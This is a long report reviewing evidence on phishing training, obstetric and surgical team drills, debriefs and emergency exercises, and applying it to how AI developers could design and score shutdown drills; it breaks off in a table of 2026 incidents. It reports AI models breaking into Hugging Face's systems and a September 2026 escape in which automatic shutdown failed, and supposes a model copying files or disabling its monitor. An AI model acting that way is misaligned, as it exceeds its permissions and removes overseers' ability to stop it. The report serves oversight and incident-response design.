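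The warning email contained no advice about spotting phishing, yet it worked about as well as the lesson, and better when measured by clicks alone. Lain and colleagues concluded that embedded training helps mainly by reminding people to be careful. But a threat of compulsory training with the boss copied in is more than a reminder, and no group received only a reminder. The trial is therefore stronger evidence that the lesson was unnecessary than that a friendly reminder would be enough.

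The company also tried several improvements. Sending people to the training page the next morning worked as well as showing it immediately, which undermines the theory that training is especially effective right after a mistake. Promising a box of chocolates for a correct report increased neither reporting nor resistance to phishing. Compulsory training for people who had failed twice produced no detectable improvement. Cybersecurity Dive, a news site that reviewed more than a dozen studies, described a similar result from 2019 at a US healthcare organization. Employees who had clicked on at least five of 15 emails had to take a course, but they remained more likely than others to click afterwards.

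Lain and colleagues then interviewed 25 employees, 20 of whom had fallen for at least two of the three emails. Most thought the exercises were a good idea, but almost none of those who had seen the training page had read it. They said they had been too busy, or had closed it as soon as they realized the email was a test. Several already knew the advice but had not been paying attention. A few had mistaken the training page for a security feature that was protecting them, as the researchers had suspected in the earlier study. The interviewees were volunteers and may have been unusually favourable, but their approval illustrates why ratings are a poor guide to later behaviour.

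*Going Spear Phishing* (Caputo, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2014), an older trial, tested what a lesson adds when everyone who clicks gets a reminder. The researchers randomly assigned 1,359 employees of an organization in Washington, DC, to a control group or to one of four training pages, and sent everyone a simulated phishing email in February, May and September 2011. People in the control group who clicked saw a short notice that the email was phishing, but no advice. Among people who clicked in February, 34 per cent of those given training clicked again in May, compared with 36 per cent of those who saw only the notice. The interval for the training's effect, calculated from these figures, runs from about 6 points worse to about 11 points better, so the lesson may have had a modest benefit that the trial was too small to detect.

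Without the control group, the organization might also have announced that training had cut clicks by nearly half, since clicks in the whole sample fell from 60 per cent in February to 32 per cent in May. The more likely reason for the drop is that the February email appeared to come from the company's own timecard system, while the May email linked to a supposed *Washington Post* article. Caputo and colleagues had tried to avoid this problem by choosing three original emails that 50 colleagues had rated as looking equally genuine. The timecard email still proved far more convincing than they expected, and they replaced the other two.

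### The evidence in favour of training

Much of the encouraging evidence comes from laboratories. CyLab, Carnegie Mellon University's security research institute, found that people who received embedded training made better decisions about emails than those who received ordinary security notices, and retained what they had learned after seven days. The training did not make them more likely to reject genuine emails. CyLab also reported a field study at a Portuguese internet provider, where people did better two days after training than before it and showed no significant decline by day seven.

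These results show that people can learn to recognize phishing when they pay attention to the lesson, as laboratory volunteers have agreed to do. Ho and colleagues mention one study in which participants spent 15 minutes on training, whereas most sessions at UC San Diego Health lasted a few seconds. Laboratory volunteers also know that their job is to judge emails. An employee trying to clear an inbox before a meeting may know how to recognize phishing but never think to use that knowledge.

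Field studies without a control group have also reported improvements. Caputo and colleagues describe a 2005 phishing exercise with nearly 10,000 New York State employees, in which 17 per cent clicked and 15 per cent started to enter personal information. The state reprimanded those who were caught and tested everyone again two months later, when 14 per cent clicked and only 8 per cent entered information. The improvement may have come from training or from a slightly less convincing second email.

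Prümmer, van Steen and van den Berg (2024), in *Assessing the effect of cybersecurity training on end-users*, pooled 69 studies and found a large average benefit of 0.75 standard deviations. The benefit was 1.02 for things that are supposed to lead to behaviour, such as knowledge and attitudes, and 0.36 for behaviour itself (95 per cent confidence interval −0.09 to 0.80). That interval runs from slight harm to a large benefit, so it doesn't support Prümmer and colleagues' conclusion that current training clearly fails to change behaviour. The studies of behaviour were too few, too small or too different from one another to give a clear answer.

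Multiplying the natural logarithm of the odds ratio from UC San Diego Health by √3/π converts it to the same scale and gives a benefit of about 0.06 standard deviations, roughly a sixth of the pooled figure for behaviour. An organization planning to use ordinary embedded training should give more weight to the lower figure, because it comes from a very large randomized trial of what organizations actually do. An earlier meta-analysis, *How effective are social engineering interventions?*, covered 19 experimental studies with 23,146 people and also found that effects differed substantially between interventions, which a single average for "training" hides.

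### Why the studies disagree

The studies differed in the outcomes they measured, what they compared training with, and the time before people were retested. The table arranges the main field studies by time to retest.

| Study | What training was compared with | Time before the next test | Result with training |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyLab, in Portugal | The same people before training | 2 to 7 days | Better performance |
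| Lain and colleagues (2024) | No response to a mistake | At least 2 weeks | Fewer people fell for all three emails |
| Ho and colleagues | An error page | About a month | 1.7 points fewer clicks |
| Lain and colleagues (2021) | No training page | About 2 months on average | 0.9 points more clicks |
| Rozema and Davis | No course beforehand | Up to 3 months | No clear difference |
| Caputo and colleagues | A notice that the email was phishing | 3 to 4 months | No clear difference |

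The encouraging results are near the top. Lain and colleagues proposed in 2024 that a training page makes people more alert for a few weeks and that earlier trials had waited too long to see this. The pattern fits their proposal, but the studies differed in so many other ways that it is only suggestive. The 15-month trial sent most of its emails at random intervals, so comparing people who had short and long gaps between emails could test the idea more directly. Knowledge may last longer than alertness. According to Cybersecurity Dive, researchers found in 2020 that people were still better at telling real emails from fake ones four months after training, but not after six.

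Fading alertness could explain why a benefit disappears, but not why trained people clicked more often than the control group in the 15-month trial. Something like the false sense of security is still needed to explain that result.

The control group determines which part of the training a trial can measure. Caputo and colleagues told their control group about the mistake, so both groups received that reminder and the trial measured only what the lesson added. In the six-week trial, the Swiss company told its control group nothing, so that trial measured the combined effect of the lesson and the reminder. The control group at UC San Diego Health saw an error page, which falls between these two designs because a suspicious employee might have guessed what had happened.

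Even within one trial, the conclusion can depend on the outcome measured. In the six-week Swiss trial, the training page significantly reduced how often people entered a password, but not how often they clicked. Someone who clicks the link but closes the website without entering a password would fail the test at UC San Diego Health but pass the Swiss one. Either rule may be reasonable, since some attacks need only a click and others need a password.

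Companies can also lower their click rates by sending phishing emails that are easier to spot. Rozema and Davis rated the difficulty of each email on the Phish Scale, a method from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) that combines how many warning signs an email contains with how well its subject fits the recipient's work. Click rates were 7.0 per cent for easy emails and 15.0 per cent for hard ones. A security team with a target of 2 per cent could therefore get closer to it by sending easier emails, without making the company any safer.

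### Reporting protects other people

The most encouraging behaviour in this literature also comes from the 15-month trial in which trained staff clicked more. The company had given employees a button for reporting suspicious emails, and 4,260 participants used it at least once. They kept reporting throughout the trial with no sign of fatigue. About 10 per cent of the reports of simulated emails arrived within five minutes of delivery, and 30 to 40 per cent within half an hour.

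Lain and colleagues estimated that an attack on 100 employees would produce between 8 and 25 reports. If each report has a 10 per cent chance of arriving within five minutes, the chance of at least one early report is between 57 and 93 per cent. It rises to at least 94 per cent within half an hour. Once a report arrives, the security team can remove the email from everyone else's inbox. In the last five months of the study, employees' reports revealed 252 real phishing campaigns totalling 28,830 emails. Automated checks handled most of the reports, so staff had to examine only about 1.5 emails a day by hand.

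Although one careless person out of 100 can let an attacker in, one alert person can protect the other 99 by reporting the lure early, provided that someone acts on the report. However, Rozema and Davis found that the first report came before the first click for only about half of the 17 lures that drew both.

These results show that reporting is practical, but not that training increases it. Every participant in the 15-month trial had the button, so there was no comparison group without it. Lain and colleagues found that people who received positive feedback on a report later reported more. But only people who had correctly reported a malicious email received that feedback, so the comparison is partly between skilled and unskilled reporters. In Rozema and Davis's trial, training did not significantly increase reporting.

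Reporting can be more common than clicking, at least with some emails. *Phish Out of Water* (Jacobs, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated campaign that NIST ran with Walmart among more than 50,000 employees, in which 16.8 per cent reported the email and 7.2 per cent clicked. The researchers were testing different warning signs in emails rather than training, so the figures don't show how the employees became good at reporting.

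### From clicking to incident response

Some of these findings should apply to AI safety exercises. Mock alarms can vary in difficulty as much as phishing emails do. If the first probe shows a model quietly copying files and the second shows it announcing that it will disable its monitor, engineers will appear to improve because the second is easier to spot. A record that every engineer completed a course is weak evidence of what they will do at work. A test the week after a drill may mostly measure recent memory of the drill, when the company needs to know how people will respond months later.

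The size of the effects is much less likely to carry over to AI safety drills. People usually click a phishing link in a momentary lapse of attention, and many who clicked already knew the rules. An engineer deciding whether to pause a training run has minutes to think, and may need technical skill, the right permissions and the courage to interrupt expensive work. An afternoon-long drill also gives far more practice than a web page that most people close within 10 seconds. The phishing trials give little reason to expect much from a short online module about AI incidents, but they are weak evidence about whether a realistic shutdown drill works.

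The effect of training on incident response also depends on how a team divides the work. Suppose that stopping a run requires three engineers, one to notice the alarm, one to diagnose it and one to halt the run. If training raises each engineer's chance of doing their part from 88 to 90 per cent, the team's chance of success rises from 68 to 73 per cent (0.88³ and 0.90³). If any one of the three could stop the run alone, the same training would barely help, raising the team's chance of success from 99.8 to 99.9 per cent.

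Even this calculation assumes that the engineers act independently, as people reading their own email mostly do. In a real incident, one engineer may hesitate because a senior colleague seems unconcerned, or halt the run because a colleague insists. A company can observe this influence only by testing the team together.

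## When drills and debriefs have changed practice

Hospitals, airlines and emergency planners have long tested whole teams together. Their best drills appear to have changed what people do in real emergencies far more than a phishing training web page changes how people treat email. But most of the large improvements come from studies that compared the same workplace before and after training, and these improvements tend to shrink or disappear when researchers add a control group. The studies also differ from the phishing trials in so many ways that nobody can say how much of the advantage comes from training people as a team.

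### Obstetric drills in Bristol

In shoulder dystocia, a baby's head is born but a shoulder catches behind the mother's pelvic bone. Staff have only minutes to free the baby, and pulling on the head can injure the brachial plexus, the nerves that control the arm. Like shoulder dystocia, a serious AI incident could easily be rare and fast, and take several people with different skills to handle well.

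Southmead Hospital in Bristol, England, began drilling its maternity staff for obstetric emergencies in 2000. Midwives, obstetricians and anaesthetists attended a one-day course together and practised with mannequins and actors. The course grew into PROMPT (Practical Obstetric Multi-Professional Training), which hospitals in several countries now use.

In 2006 Tim Draycott, an obstetrician at Southmead, and colleagues compared babies born there in 1998–99, before the training, with babies born in 2001–03, after it. Papageorgiou, Brodowski and colleagues (2025) report in *Practical obstetric multi-professional training (PROMPT)* that the number of babies with an Apgar score of 6 or lower five minutes after birth fell from 73 of 8,430 (0.87 per cent) to 49 of 11,030 (0.44 per cent). The Apgar score rates a newborn's breathing, heart rate and other signs from 0 to 10. Brain injuries linked to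 a lack of oxygen fell from 23 (0.27 per cent) to 15 (0.14 per cent). Both rates roughly halved, with about four fewer low scores and one fewer brain injury per 1,000 births.

The study had no control group. This is a particular problem if a hospital starts a training programme after several bad years, because results tend to improve after bad years even without training.

*Prevention of brachial plexus injury* (2015) has the same weakness, but it covers 12 years of training and includes data on what staff did as well as what happened to the babies. The last column of the table combines its injury counts with birth totals from Papageorgiou and colleagues.

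| Period | Cases of shoulder dystocia | Cases in which staff used a recognized manoeuvre | Cases with nerve injury at birth | Nerve injuries per 10,000 eligible births |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training (1996–99) | 324 | 46.3% | 7.4% | 15 |
| Early training (2001–04) | 262 | 92.0% | 2.3% | 5 |
| Late training (2009–12) | 562 | 99.8% | 1.3% | 4 |

Staff recorded shoulder dystocia in 2.0 per cent of births before the training and 3.3 per cent in the late period. If the course taught them to notice and record milder cases, injuries per case would fall even if nobody's technique improved. Injuries per birth don't depend on how many cases staff record. They fell by about 70 per cent between the first two periods and hardly changed after that, so the later fall in injuries per case probably reflects the extra diagnoses.

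The figures for manoeuvres come from notes the staff wrote themselves, and a course that teaches a manoeuvre also teaches people to write it down. Better record-keeping may therefore explain some of the rise from 46 to 92 per cent, but it is much less likely to explain why fewer babies had injured arms.

Southmead also drilled its staff for umbilical cord prolapse, in which the cord slips out ahead of the baby and the baby presses on it, cutting off its blood flow. The time from diagnosis to delivery fell from 25 to 14 minutes, and the share of cases in which staff acted to relieve the pressure rose from 35 to 82 per cent. Both changes were statistically significant even with only 34 cases before the training and 28 after. Admissions to intensive care also fell, from 38 to 22 per cent, but with so few cases, this could have been chance. An AI developer with a handful of incidents a year would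 likewise be able to detect a large change in what its engineers do long before it could detect a change in harm.

### The same training in Scotland

A randomized trial called THISTLE tested whether other hospitals could repeat Bristol's success. *Effect of hands-on interprofessional simulation training for local emergencies in Scotland* (Lenguerrand, Winter and colleagues, 2019) covers 87,204 births in 12 maternity units between 2014 and 2016. The units received the PROMPT package and were meant to run their own courses for all their staff. They started on randomly assigned dates, so units still waiting served as a comparison for those that had begun (a stepped-wedge design).

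The share of babies with low Apgar scores rose from 1.32 per cent before the training to 1.59 per cent after it, which is partly why Papageorgiou and colleagues list the trial under "worsened outcomes". These raw figures are misleading because most of the "after" births in a stepped-wedge trial come late in the study, so any general upward trend makes the training look harmful. Once Lenguerrand and colleagues adjusted for time, the odds of a low score were 21 per cent lower after a unit's scheduled start date (odds ratio 0.79, 95 per cent confidence interval 0.63 to 1.01).

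Some units started the course early or late, and two never ran it. When the researchers used the actual start dates rather than the scheduled ones, the benefit disappeared (odds ratio 1.01, interval 0.84 to 1.22). An analysis by scheduled date is usually more trustworthy because it preserves the random assignment. But it also counts some untrained units as trained, which should hide part of any real benefit. A benefit that appears only in that analysis may therefore well be due to chance.

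Neither analysis is compatible with a halving like Bristol's. The Scottish units also started with a higher rate of low scores than Southmead, so they had room to improve.

The researchers' main explanation is that many units did not deliver the training properly. Some left out the sessions on monitoring the baby's heartbeat, and several left out shoulder dystocia. Nobody knew what share of staff had attended, but the researchers thought it unlikely that units had reached the 90 to 95 per cent seen in earlier successes. A separate national programme on monitoring was also competing for attention.

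This is plausible, but the researchers had no attendance figures to test it, and units that had been running the course for longer did no better. Draycott and other developers of PROMPT helped to run the trial, so hostility to the training doesn't explain the result, although their involvement may explain why they looked for faults in its delivery. Even if they are right, the result is a concern for managers, because many organizations will fail to run a programme that works only when nearly everyone attends and nobody drops a session.

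Southmead may also have been an unusual place. Liberati, Tarrant and colleagues (2019), in *How to be a very safe maternity unit*, observed its staff for about 143 hours. They saw people settle disagreements by discussion instead of rank, and let whoever had the most relevant expertise lead in an emergency. On one shift, a senior obstetrician wanted to bring a woman up to the delivery suite right away, but listened to the midwife coordinator and agreed to go and see the woman first. Liberati and colleagues think that the drills and these habits strengthened each other. They studied only one unit, so they could not show that less successful hospitals lack the same habits, and two of the unit's senior staff were co-authors. But if drills depend on staff being willing to listen to one another, buying Southmead's course will not be enough for another hospital to get the same results.

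Papageorgiou and colleagues reach a more positive conclusion in their review, where 37 of 42 studies reported improvements. This count gives a small before-and-after comparison as much weight as a trial with 87,204 births. One of the successes is their own hospital in Hannover, where nerve injuries fell from 7 in 48 cases of shoulder dystocia to 1 in 23, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

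### What other randomized trials of obstetric drills found

Cochrane, an organization that reviews medical research, pooled eight randomized trials in *Simulation-based obstetric team training to improve the overall outcome* (2020). The review concluded that training probably improves how obstetric teams perform in practice. The effect on patients was less clear. Low Apgar scores were about equally common with and without training (risk ratio 0.99, interval 0.85 to 1.15), but in one Dutch trial training halved the number of babies injured after shoulder dystocia (risk ratio 0.50, interval 0.25 to 0.99).

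One interpretation is that a drill helps with the emergency people rehearsed, while a broad measure of newborn health includes many babies whom no drill could have helped. But the difference in injuries is barely statistically significant, and one trial is limited evidence.

Papageorgiou and colleagues write that trained units in the same Dutch trial gave more large blood transfusions and more often removed the womb or blocked its blood supply to stop heavy bleeding. The Dutch researchers thought staff were treating bleeding more actively, as the course encouraged, and left severe bleeding out of the measure of harm in their cost analysis. They may have been right, but the exclusion also removed a result that counted against the training. A company could face the same problem if engineers paused more training runs after a shutdown drill, since the extra pauses might be either prompt responses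 to danger or expensive false alarms.

### Surgical teams in veterans' hospitals

The US Veterans Health Administration (VHA) ran one of the largest team training programmes in medicine. Each hospital closed its operating rooms for a day so that surgeons, anaesthetists, nurses and technicians could train together. They learned to challenge one another about risks and to use a checklist to guide briefings before each operation and debriefings after it. Coaches then interviewed each team by phone four times over the following year.

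*Association Between Implementation of a Medical Team Training Program and Surgical Mortality* (Neily, Mills and colleagues, 2010) covers 182,409 operations at 108 hospitals. Deaths within 30 days of surgery fell by 18 per cent over a year in the 74 hospitals that had the training, compared with 7 per cent in the 34 still waiting for it.

The trained hospitals started with a higher death rate, which weakens the comparison. Their rate fell from 17 deaths per 1,000 operations to 14, while the rate at the untrained hospitals fell from 15 to 14. The trained hospitals might have had a bad year and then returned to their normal rate even without the training.

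The VHA did not randomize the order of training either. It asked regional directors to rank their preferred dates by how ready their hospitals were, and a hospital that is ready for team training may already be improving. Neily and colleagues also measured change over different years for some hospitals, from 2006 to 2007 for the untrained hospitals but from 2007 to 2008 for 32 of the 74 trained ones.

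Chance could also explain the difference. A simple calculation from the published intervals suggests that mortality fell about 12 per cent further in the trained hospitals, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 25 per cent further to 4 per cent less.

To account for the unequal starting points, Neily and colleagues compared hospitals that were similar in mortality, complications, size and location. The decline in mortality was about 50 per cent greater in the trained hospitals, a statistically significant difference. (*Dedicated teams to optimize quality and safety of surgery*, a later review, misreports this as a fall in mortality of "almost 50%".) The matching answers the objection about baselines reasonably well, but it does not account for readiness, which the researchers did not match.

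They also found about 0.5 fewer deaths per 1,000 operations for each additional quarter a hospital spent in the programme. This is encouraging, but the hospitals with the most quarters were also the ones that started earliest. Young-Xu, Neily and Mills (2011) found in *Association between implementation of a medical team training program and surgical morbidity* that complications improved as well, but they used data from the same programme, so the same objections apply.

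The teams' own accounts make a real effect more believable. During briefings, some teams learned that a patient was taking blood thinners or that they needed more equipment, in time to act. These accounts also suggest that the new routine may have mattered more than the day of training. The VHA required hospitals to hold briefings, but no group of hospitals adopted them without the course, so the effects of the two can't be separated.

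Two related studies were less encouraging than the 2010 VHA result. According to *Dedicated teams to optimize quality and safety of surgery*, mortality at one hospital fell from 2.7 to 1 per cent nine months after team training but had risen to 1.5 per cent a year later. In the other, a trial that randomized hospitals, mortality fell in both the trained and the untrained groups, with no significant difference between them. The interval was so wide (0.38 to 1.72) that the trial neither confirms nor contradicts the VHA result.

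### Aviation crews

The VHA adapted its course from crew resource management, a type of training airlines developed after crashes where someone in the cockpit had noticed a problem but the captain had not acted on it. According to *Simulation-based education for building clinical teams*, this training usually begins with a talk on how good crews share information and back one another up. The crew then practises in a realistic simulation and discusses its performance afterwards, often using a video recording.

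Eduardo Salas, an American psychologist who studies teams, and colleagues reviewed 58 published accounts of this training in 2001 and another 28 in 2006. They sorted the evidence by Kirkpatrick's four levels. Participants generally liked the training, and many studies found that they learned from it and behaved differently, although the second review found more mixed results. Many evaluations relied on participants' reactions and attitudes, and few measured safety. The reviewers could not say whether the training had made flying safer.

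Airlines may never be able to establish whether crew training prevents fatal accidents. These accidents are too rare to compare between trained and untrained crews, and few untrained crews are left.

Attitudes are much easier to measure than behaviour. *Learning from safety incidents in high-reliability organizations* describes a New Zealand study in which a safety-attitudes questionnaire found that flight attendants and cabin crew understood one another's roles better after training. The questionnaire could not show whether a flight attendant would interrupt a busy captain. Hospitals adopted the training, and their evaluations had the same weakness. In *Effectiveness of classroom based crew resource management training*, Kemper, de Bruijne and colleagues (2011) judged the medical evidence on behaviour inconclusive because the studies had weak designs and seldom observed staff directly.

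### Debriefs

A debrief, which armies call an after-action review, is a structured discussion of what happened, why, and what to do next time. It can follow a drill or a real incident. The experimental evidence for debriefs is better than for most of the exercises in this section.

In a 2013 meta-analysis of 46 samples with 2,136 people, Scott Tannenbaum and Christopher Cerasoli found that debriefs improved performance by an average of 0.67 standard deviations, with similar results for individuals and teams. In 2021, Nathanael Keiser and Winfred Arthur pooled 61 studies and found an average improvement of 0.79 standard deviations.

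People often quote the earlier result as a percentage. *"A debriefer must be neutral" and other debriefing myths*, for example, puts the average improvement in performance at 20 to 25 per cent. The 25 probably comes from percentiles, since a gain of 0.67 standard deviations moves an average team from the 50th to the 75th percentile on a bell curve. It does not necessarily mean that a team will finish a task in three-quarters of the time, because how much faster or more accurate the team becomes depends on how widely teams differ at the task.

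These studies often measured performance by a score on another simulated task, sometimes soon after the first. An organization can reasonably expect a debriefed team to do better the next time it faces something similar, but it can be much less certain that the team will do better six months later in an emergency that looks different.

The evidence on how to run a debrief is thinner. *Facilitator-guided vs self-guided debriefing in immersive virtual reality paediatric emergency training*, a small randomized study from 2026, compared debriefs led by an instructor with debriefs that participants ran themselves. Participants rated the instructor-led debriefs as more effective. Yet average teamwork scores rose by 1.2 points in the instructor-led group and 1.4 in the self-guided group. (Everyone had some kind of debrief, so practice alone might explain both improvements.)

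In *Effects of using a cognitive aid on content and feasibility of debriefings*, researchers gave some instructors a written guide to debriefing. The guide helped them avoid repetition and cover the intended topics, but it had no detectable effect on teamwork in the last simulated emergency.

### Health emergency exercises

Governments rehearse for pandemics, chemical releases and terrorist attacks, often with tabletop exercises much like those AI companies run. *A Conceptual Framework to Measure Systems' Performance during Emergency Preparedness Exercises* puts US spending on health security since 2002 at well over $20 billion, but describes the evidence that disaster response has improved as largely anecdotal.

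In 2017 Elena Skryabina and colleagues published a scoping review of research on the value of health emergency exercises. Much of the evidence came from participants' reports of what they had learned or how prepared they felt. *Enhancing the design, conduct and evaluation of public health emergency preparedness exercises* (2025) re-examined the 86 studies from that review along with 353 newer search results, and found only 15 relevant to public health agencies. One of those 15 drew lessons from 31 tabletop exercises that RAND had developed with US health departments. It relied on participants' self-evaluations, feedback forms, debriefs and reports written after the exercises, so it could not show how the departments performed in a real outbreak.

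More recent exercises have relied on the same kind of evidence. *Preparing for the next respiratory pathogen pandemic* describes national tabletop exercises in four countries. In the Cook Islands and Mongolia, more than 85 per cent of participants agreed that they were better prepared for a future emergency, but no emergency had tested whether they were.

*Using exercises to improve public health preparedness* provides evidence a little closer to real events. Countries in Asia, the Middle East and Africa that had held joint exercises reported that the exercises had improved their response to the 2009 influenza pandemic. The same participants rated exercises lowest for identifying key gaps. That criticism deserves some weight, because people are usually polite on feedback forms and finding gaps is one of the main reasons to hold an exercise.

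The exercises may still have been useful, even though this evidence is weak. For example, a tabletop exercise may introduce officials who later need to call one another urgently, and a feedback form would not capture that benefit. But the research supports discussions of the kind AI companies are holding far less than it supports practising a physical response.

### Which features seem to matter

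Designers of drills broadly agree that people should often rehearse the actual actions, with the colleagues and equipment they would have in a real emergency, and get specific feedback. Southmead followed nearly all of this advice at once, so its results cannot show which parts were necessary.

Cochrane's *The effects of interactive training of healthcare providers* (2019) compared 11 randomized trials of training for life-threatening emergencies. It found no clear link between the training's success and where it took place, how long it lasted, whether different professions trained together or what share of staff attended. With so few trials, which all measured different things, the review could easily have missed a feature that matters.

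The case for rehearsing actions instead of only discussing them rests mostly on loose comparisons. In *The active components of effective training in obstetric emergencies*, Siassakos, Crofts and colleagues point out that results on labour wards have improved after obstetric drills that include teamwork, but not after general teamwork courses borrowed from aviation. The commentary comes from the group behind PROMPT and predates the Scottish trial. Papageorgiou and colleagues add that deaths from obstetric haemorrhage in South Africa rose by 40 per cent when staff were taught without practical training, while maternal deaths fell by 11 per cent after the country adopted a course based on PROMPT. National death rates change for many reasons, so this is weak evidence that practical training made the difference.

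There is better evidence that a team's performance depends on more than its members' knowledge. In a British study that Papageorgiou and colleagues describe, 19 teams of six treated an actor or mannequin simulating eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that causes seizures. Members' scores on knowledge tests were not significantly related to how efficiently their team gave the essential drug. The more efficient teams declared the emergency aloud sooner and more often confirmed instructions back to the person who gave them. Their members left the room less often, a median of three times compared with six. Nineteen teams are too few to rule out a modest role for knowledge, and clear communication may be a sign of a good team rather than the cause.

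Equipment is one of the few features of drills that researchers have tested separately. In a trial of shoulder dystocia training, 94 per cent of staff who had practised on a realistic mannequin later delivered the simulated baby, compared with 72 per cent of those who had used a simple one. The realistic-mannequin group also used less force, but only 22 per cent of them called for a paediatrician, compared with 47 per cent of the other group. Realistic equipment may have improved their manual skills while drawing their attention away from other tasks. A shutdown drill could similarly make engineers quick with the stop control but leave them forgetting to tell the security team.

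Skills fade, so frequent practice makes sense, but nobody knows the best interval between drills. Papageorgiou and colleagues report that many staff kept their skills for 6 to 12 months after a drill, while others needed to practise sooner. The Dutch researchers estimated that one refresher session would prevent about 8 adverse outcomes per 1,000 deliveries and three would prevent about 11. Those estimates come from an economic model, not from a comparison of hospitals that held different numbers of refreshers.

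Feedback has the strongest experimental support because many debrief studies compared people who had a debrief with people who did not. It is less clear from these studies what makes feedback specific enough, or whether an expert needs to provide it.

Attendance may matter as much as any of these. Southmead releases staff from clinical work to keep attendance at 95 per cent, whereas a programme in Victoria, Australia, trained only about half of staff and had more modest results. Southmead's drills cost about €149,000 a year, and staff time accounted for 89 per cent of that. An AI developer would face similar costs, because taking the engineers who most need a shutdown drill off their work would slow it down.

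On current evidence, a developer has good reason to copy Southmead's whole arrangement and little basis for deciding what to leave out. A developer with enough teams could vary one feature at a time, for example by drilling some teams every three months and others once a year, and see which respond better to an unexpected alarm.

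## Choosing outcomes for an AI safety exercise

To find out which teams respond better to an unexpected alarm, a company has to define "better". Many exercises start with aims too vague to score. In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot*, the former US cybersecurity official Chris Krebs then suggested that every organization should be able to say whether it could spot an AI operating inside its network and whether it could shut it down fast. These are sensible questions, but two evaluators watching the same drill could disagree about whether the shutdown was fast.

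Organizers can avoid that argument by settling four things before the drill: who or what observes the response, when the clock starts and stops, which attempts count (the denominator), and what result is good enough (the pass mark). For example, they could score the aim "be ready to stop a dangerous run" if they restated it as "in at least nine of the next ten unannounced drills, the on-call team orders a halt within 30 minutes of the page, according to the company's paging and job-control logs". A page that nobody answers would count as a failure.

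Logs are better than memory for timing, because an engineer under pressure can easily mistake ten minutes for five. But logs can't show why a team made its decision, so someone also has to watch the team or read its messages. That person should have a written description of a good decision before the drill begins.

If the pass mark is nine successes in ten drills, a team that would succeed in 80 per cent of drills over the long run still has a 38 per cent chance of passing. A company that wants to be confident of a 90 per cent success rate therefore needs to run many more than ten drills, or should treat a pass as provisional.

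### When to start and stop the clock

"Response time" can mean at least five different things, and an exercise might improve one of them while leaving the rest alone.

| Measure | Clock starts when | Clock stops when |
|---|---|---|
| Time to detect | The model first crosses a boundary | A monitor or a person notices |
| Time to escalate | A monitor or a person notices | Someone with the authority to stop the run knows |
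| Time to decide | That person knows | That person orders a halt or rules the alarm false |
| Time to halt | Someone gives the order | The model produces no more output |
| Time to notify | The company knows that outsiders are affected | Someone at the affected organization has read the message |

OpenAI has published targets for parts of this sequence. It aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring system surfaces concerning activity. Its 30-minute rule of August 2026 covers the time from the page to the decision, and the 35-second limit it published in November covers the halt. If every step took the full time allowed, a model would keep running for just over an hour after the monitoring system surfaced the activity.

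These clocks start only when the monitoring system detects something, so a model could misbehave undetected for two months without the company missing a target. Drills that begin with a mock alarm don't measure detection either, because the organizers supply the alarm. To measure it, a red team could plant a harmless violation, such as a script in a training environment that tries to reach a blocked website. The clock would start at the script's first attempt, and the people who run the monitors would not know the date of the test.

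The organizers should say in advance whether the 30-minute limit applies to the order to stop the model or to the halt itself. If an engineer gives the order after 29 minutes and 50 seconds and the model stops 35 seconds later, the order meets the limit but the halt misses it. The difference hardly matters for safety, but it could decide whether the team passes.

### Separating people's time from the machine's

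The 35 seconds are a delay in Control Room, OpenAI's central system for stopping models. *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that a person or a monitor sends Control Room the identifier of a job that should stop. The next time that job requests model output, the software running the model checks whether the job still has permission and refuses the request. The delay occurs because the software keeps recent permissions in a temporary store, and OpenAI hopes to eliminate the delay. If Control Room breaks down or someone tampers with it, the software refuses requests by default.

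The 35 seconds are a maximum, and a small part of a typical halt. If a team takes 25 minutes from page to halt, the machine accounts for about 2 per cent of that time. Making the machine twice as fast would save 17 seconds, while a drill that taught engineers where to find the relevant records might save ten minutes.

The two descriptions of this figure also start timing at slightly different points. OpenAI counts from "a decision to intervene", and 凤凰网 from the moment Control Room receives the instruction. These may be seconds apart during the day, but at three in the morning an engineer who has decided to stop a run may still need to log in, find the job's identifier and work out who else must approve. Organizers should record the times of the decision and the instruction separately, because a drill can reveal the delay between them, which a test of the software cannot do.

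They also need to define what counts as a halt. Refusing further model output does not necessarily stop a program the model has already started on another machine. If the drill ends when the output stops, they could miss a script that is still copying files.

Companies can test the automated part much more thoroughly than the human part, because they don't have to wake anyone to do it. If the true chance of missing the 35-second limit is p, the chance that n independent tests all meet it is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 per cent shows that, with 95 per cent confidence, 59 tests without a miss rule out a failure rate above 5 per cent, and 299 rule out a rate above 1 per cent. A company could run 299 automated tests in a day or two, but the results are only informative if the tests cover the conditions in which the system might fail.

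### Counting steps that monitors carry out

Some decisions to stop work are moving from people to automated systems. OpenAI's monitors can pause some jobs directly, and the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reports in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) that work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model in training has reached the internet. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI set a goal of fully autonomous shutdown for severe problems.

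Suppose a company plants ten violations. Automated monitors stop seven of the runs within a minute, and the on-call team stops one of the remaining three in time. The company's overall result, eight out of ten, is what matters to anyone the model might have harmed. But reporting only that figure would hide a serious weakness, so whoever trains the team needs the team's own result, one out of three. Crediting the team with the other seven would be wrong because nobody knows what the engineers would have done without the monitors.

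The only way to find out is to make the automatic stop fail in some of the drills. This is realistic, since OpenAI's automatic shutdown failed during the escape of September 2026. Each log entry should also name the person or program that carried out the step, so that an evaluator can later separate human actions from automated ones.

Automation can make people's performance look worse as well as better. For example, engineers might handle eight easy alarms in 10 minutes each and two hard ones in 40 minutes each, an average of 16 minutes. If the company then automates the easy alarms and practice cuts the time for hard ones to 35 minutes, the engineers' average rises to 35 minutes even though they have improved. Evaluators can avoid this problem by comparing times only for alarms of similar difficulty, and by sorting the alarms before anyone sees the times.

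New tools can also shorten response times without a drill. OpenAI reported in October 2026 that a high-speed mode of Codex, its AI coding tool, had become the default for incident response and had cut investigations from hours to minutes.

### Delays in three incidents of 2026

In the three real incidents described here, the company took between 10 and 83 days to tell the affected organization, so the 30-minute limits cover a small part of the problem.

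| Incident | Date of the event | Date the company told the organization affected | Days between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | July 11 | By July 21 | 10 at most |
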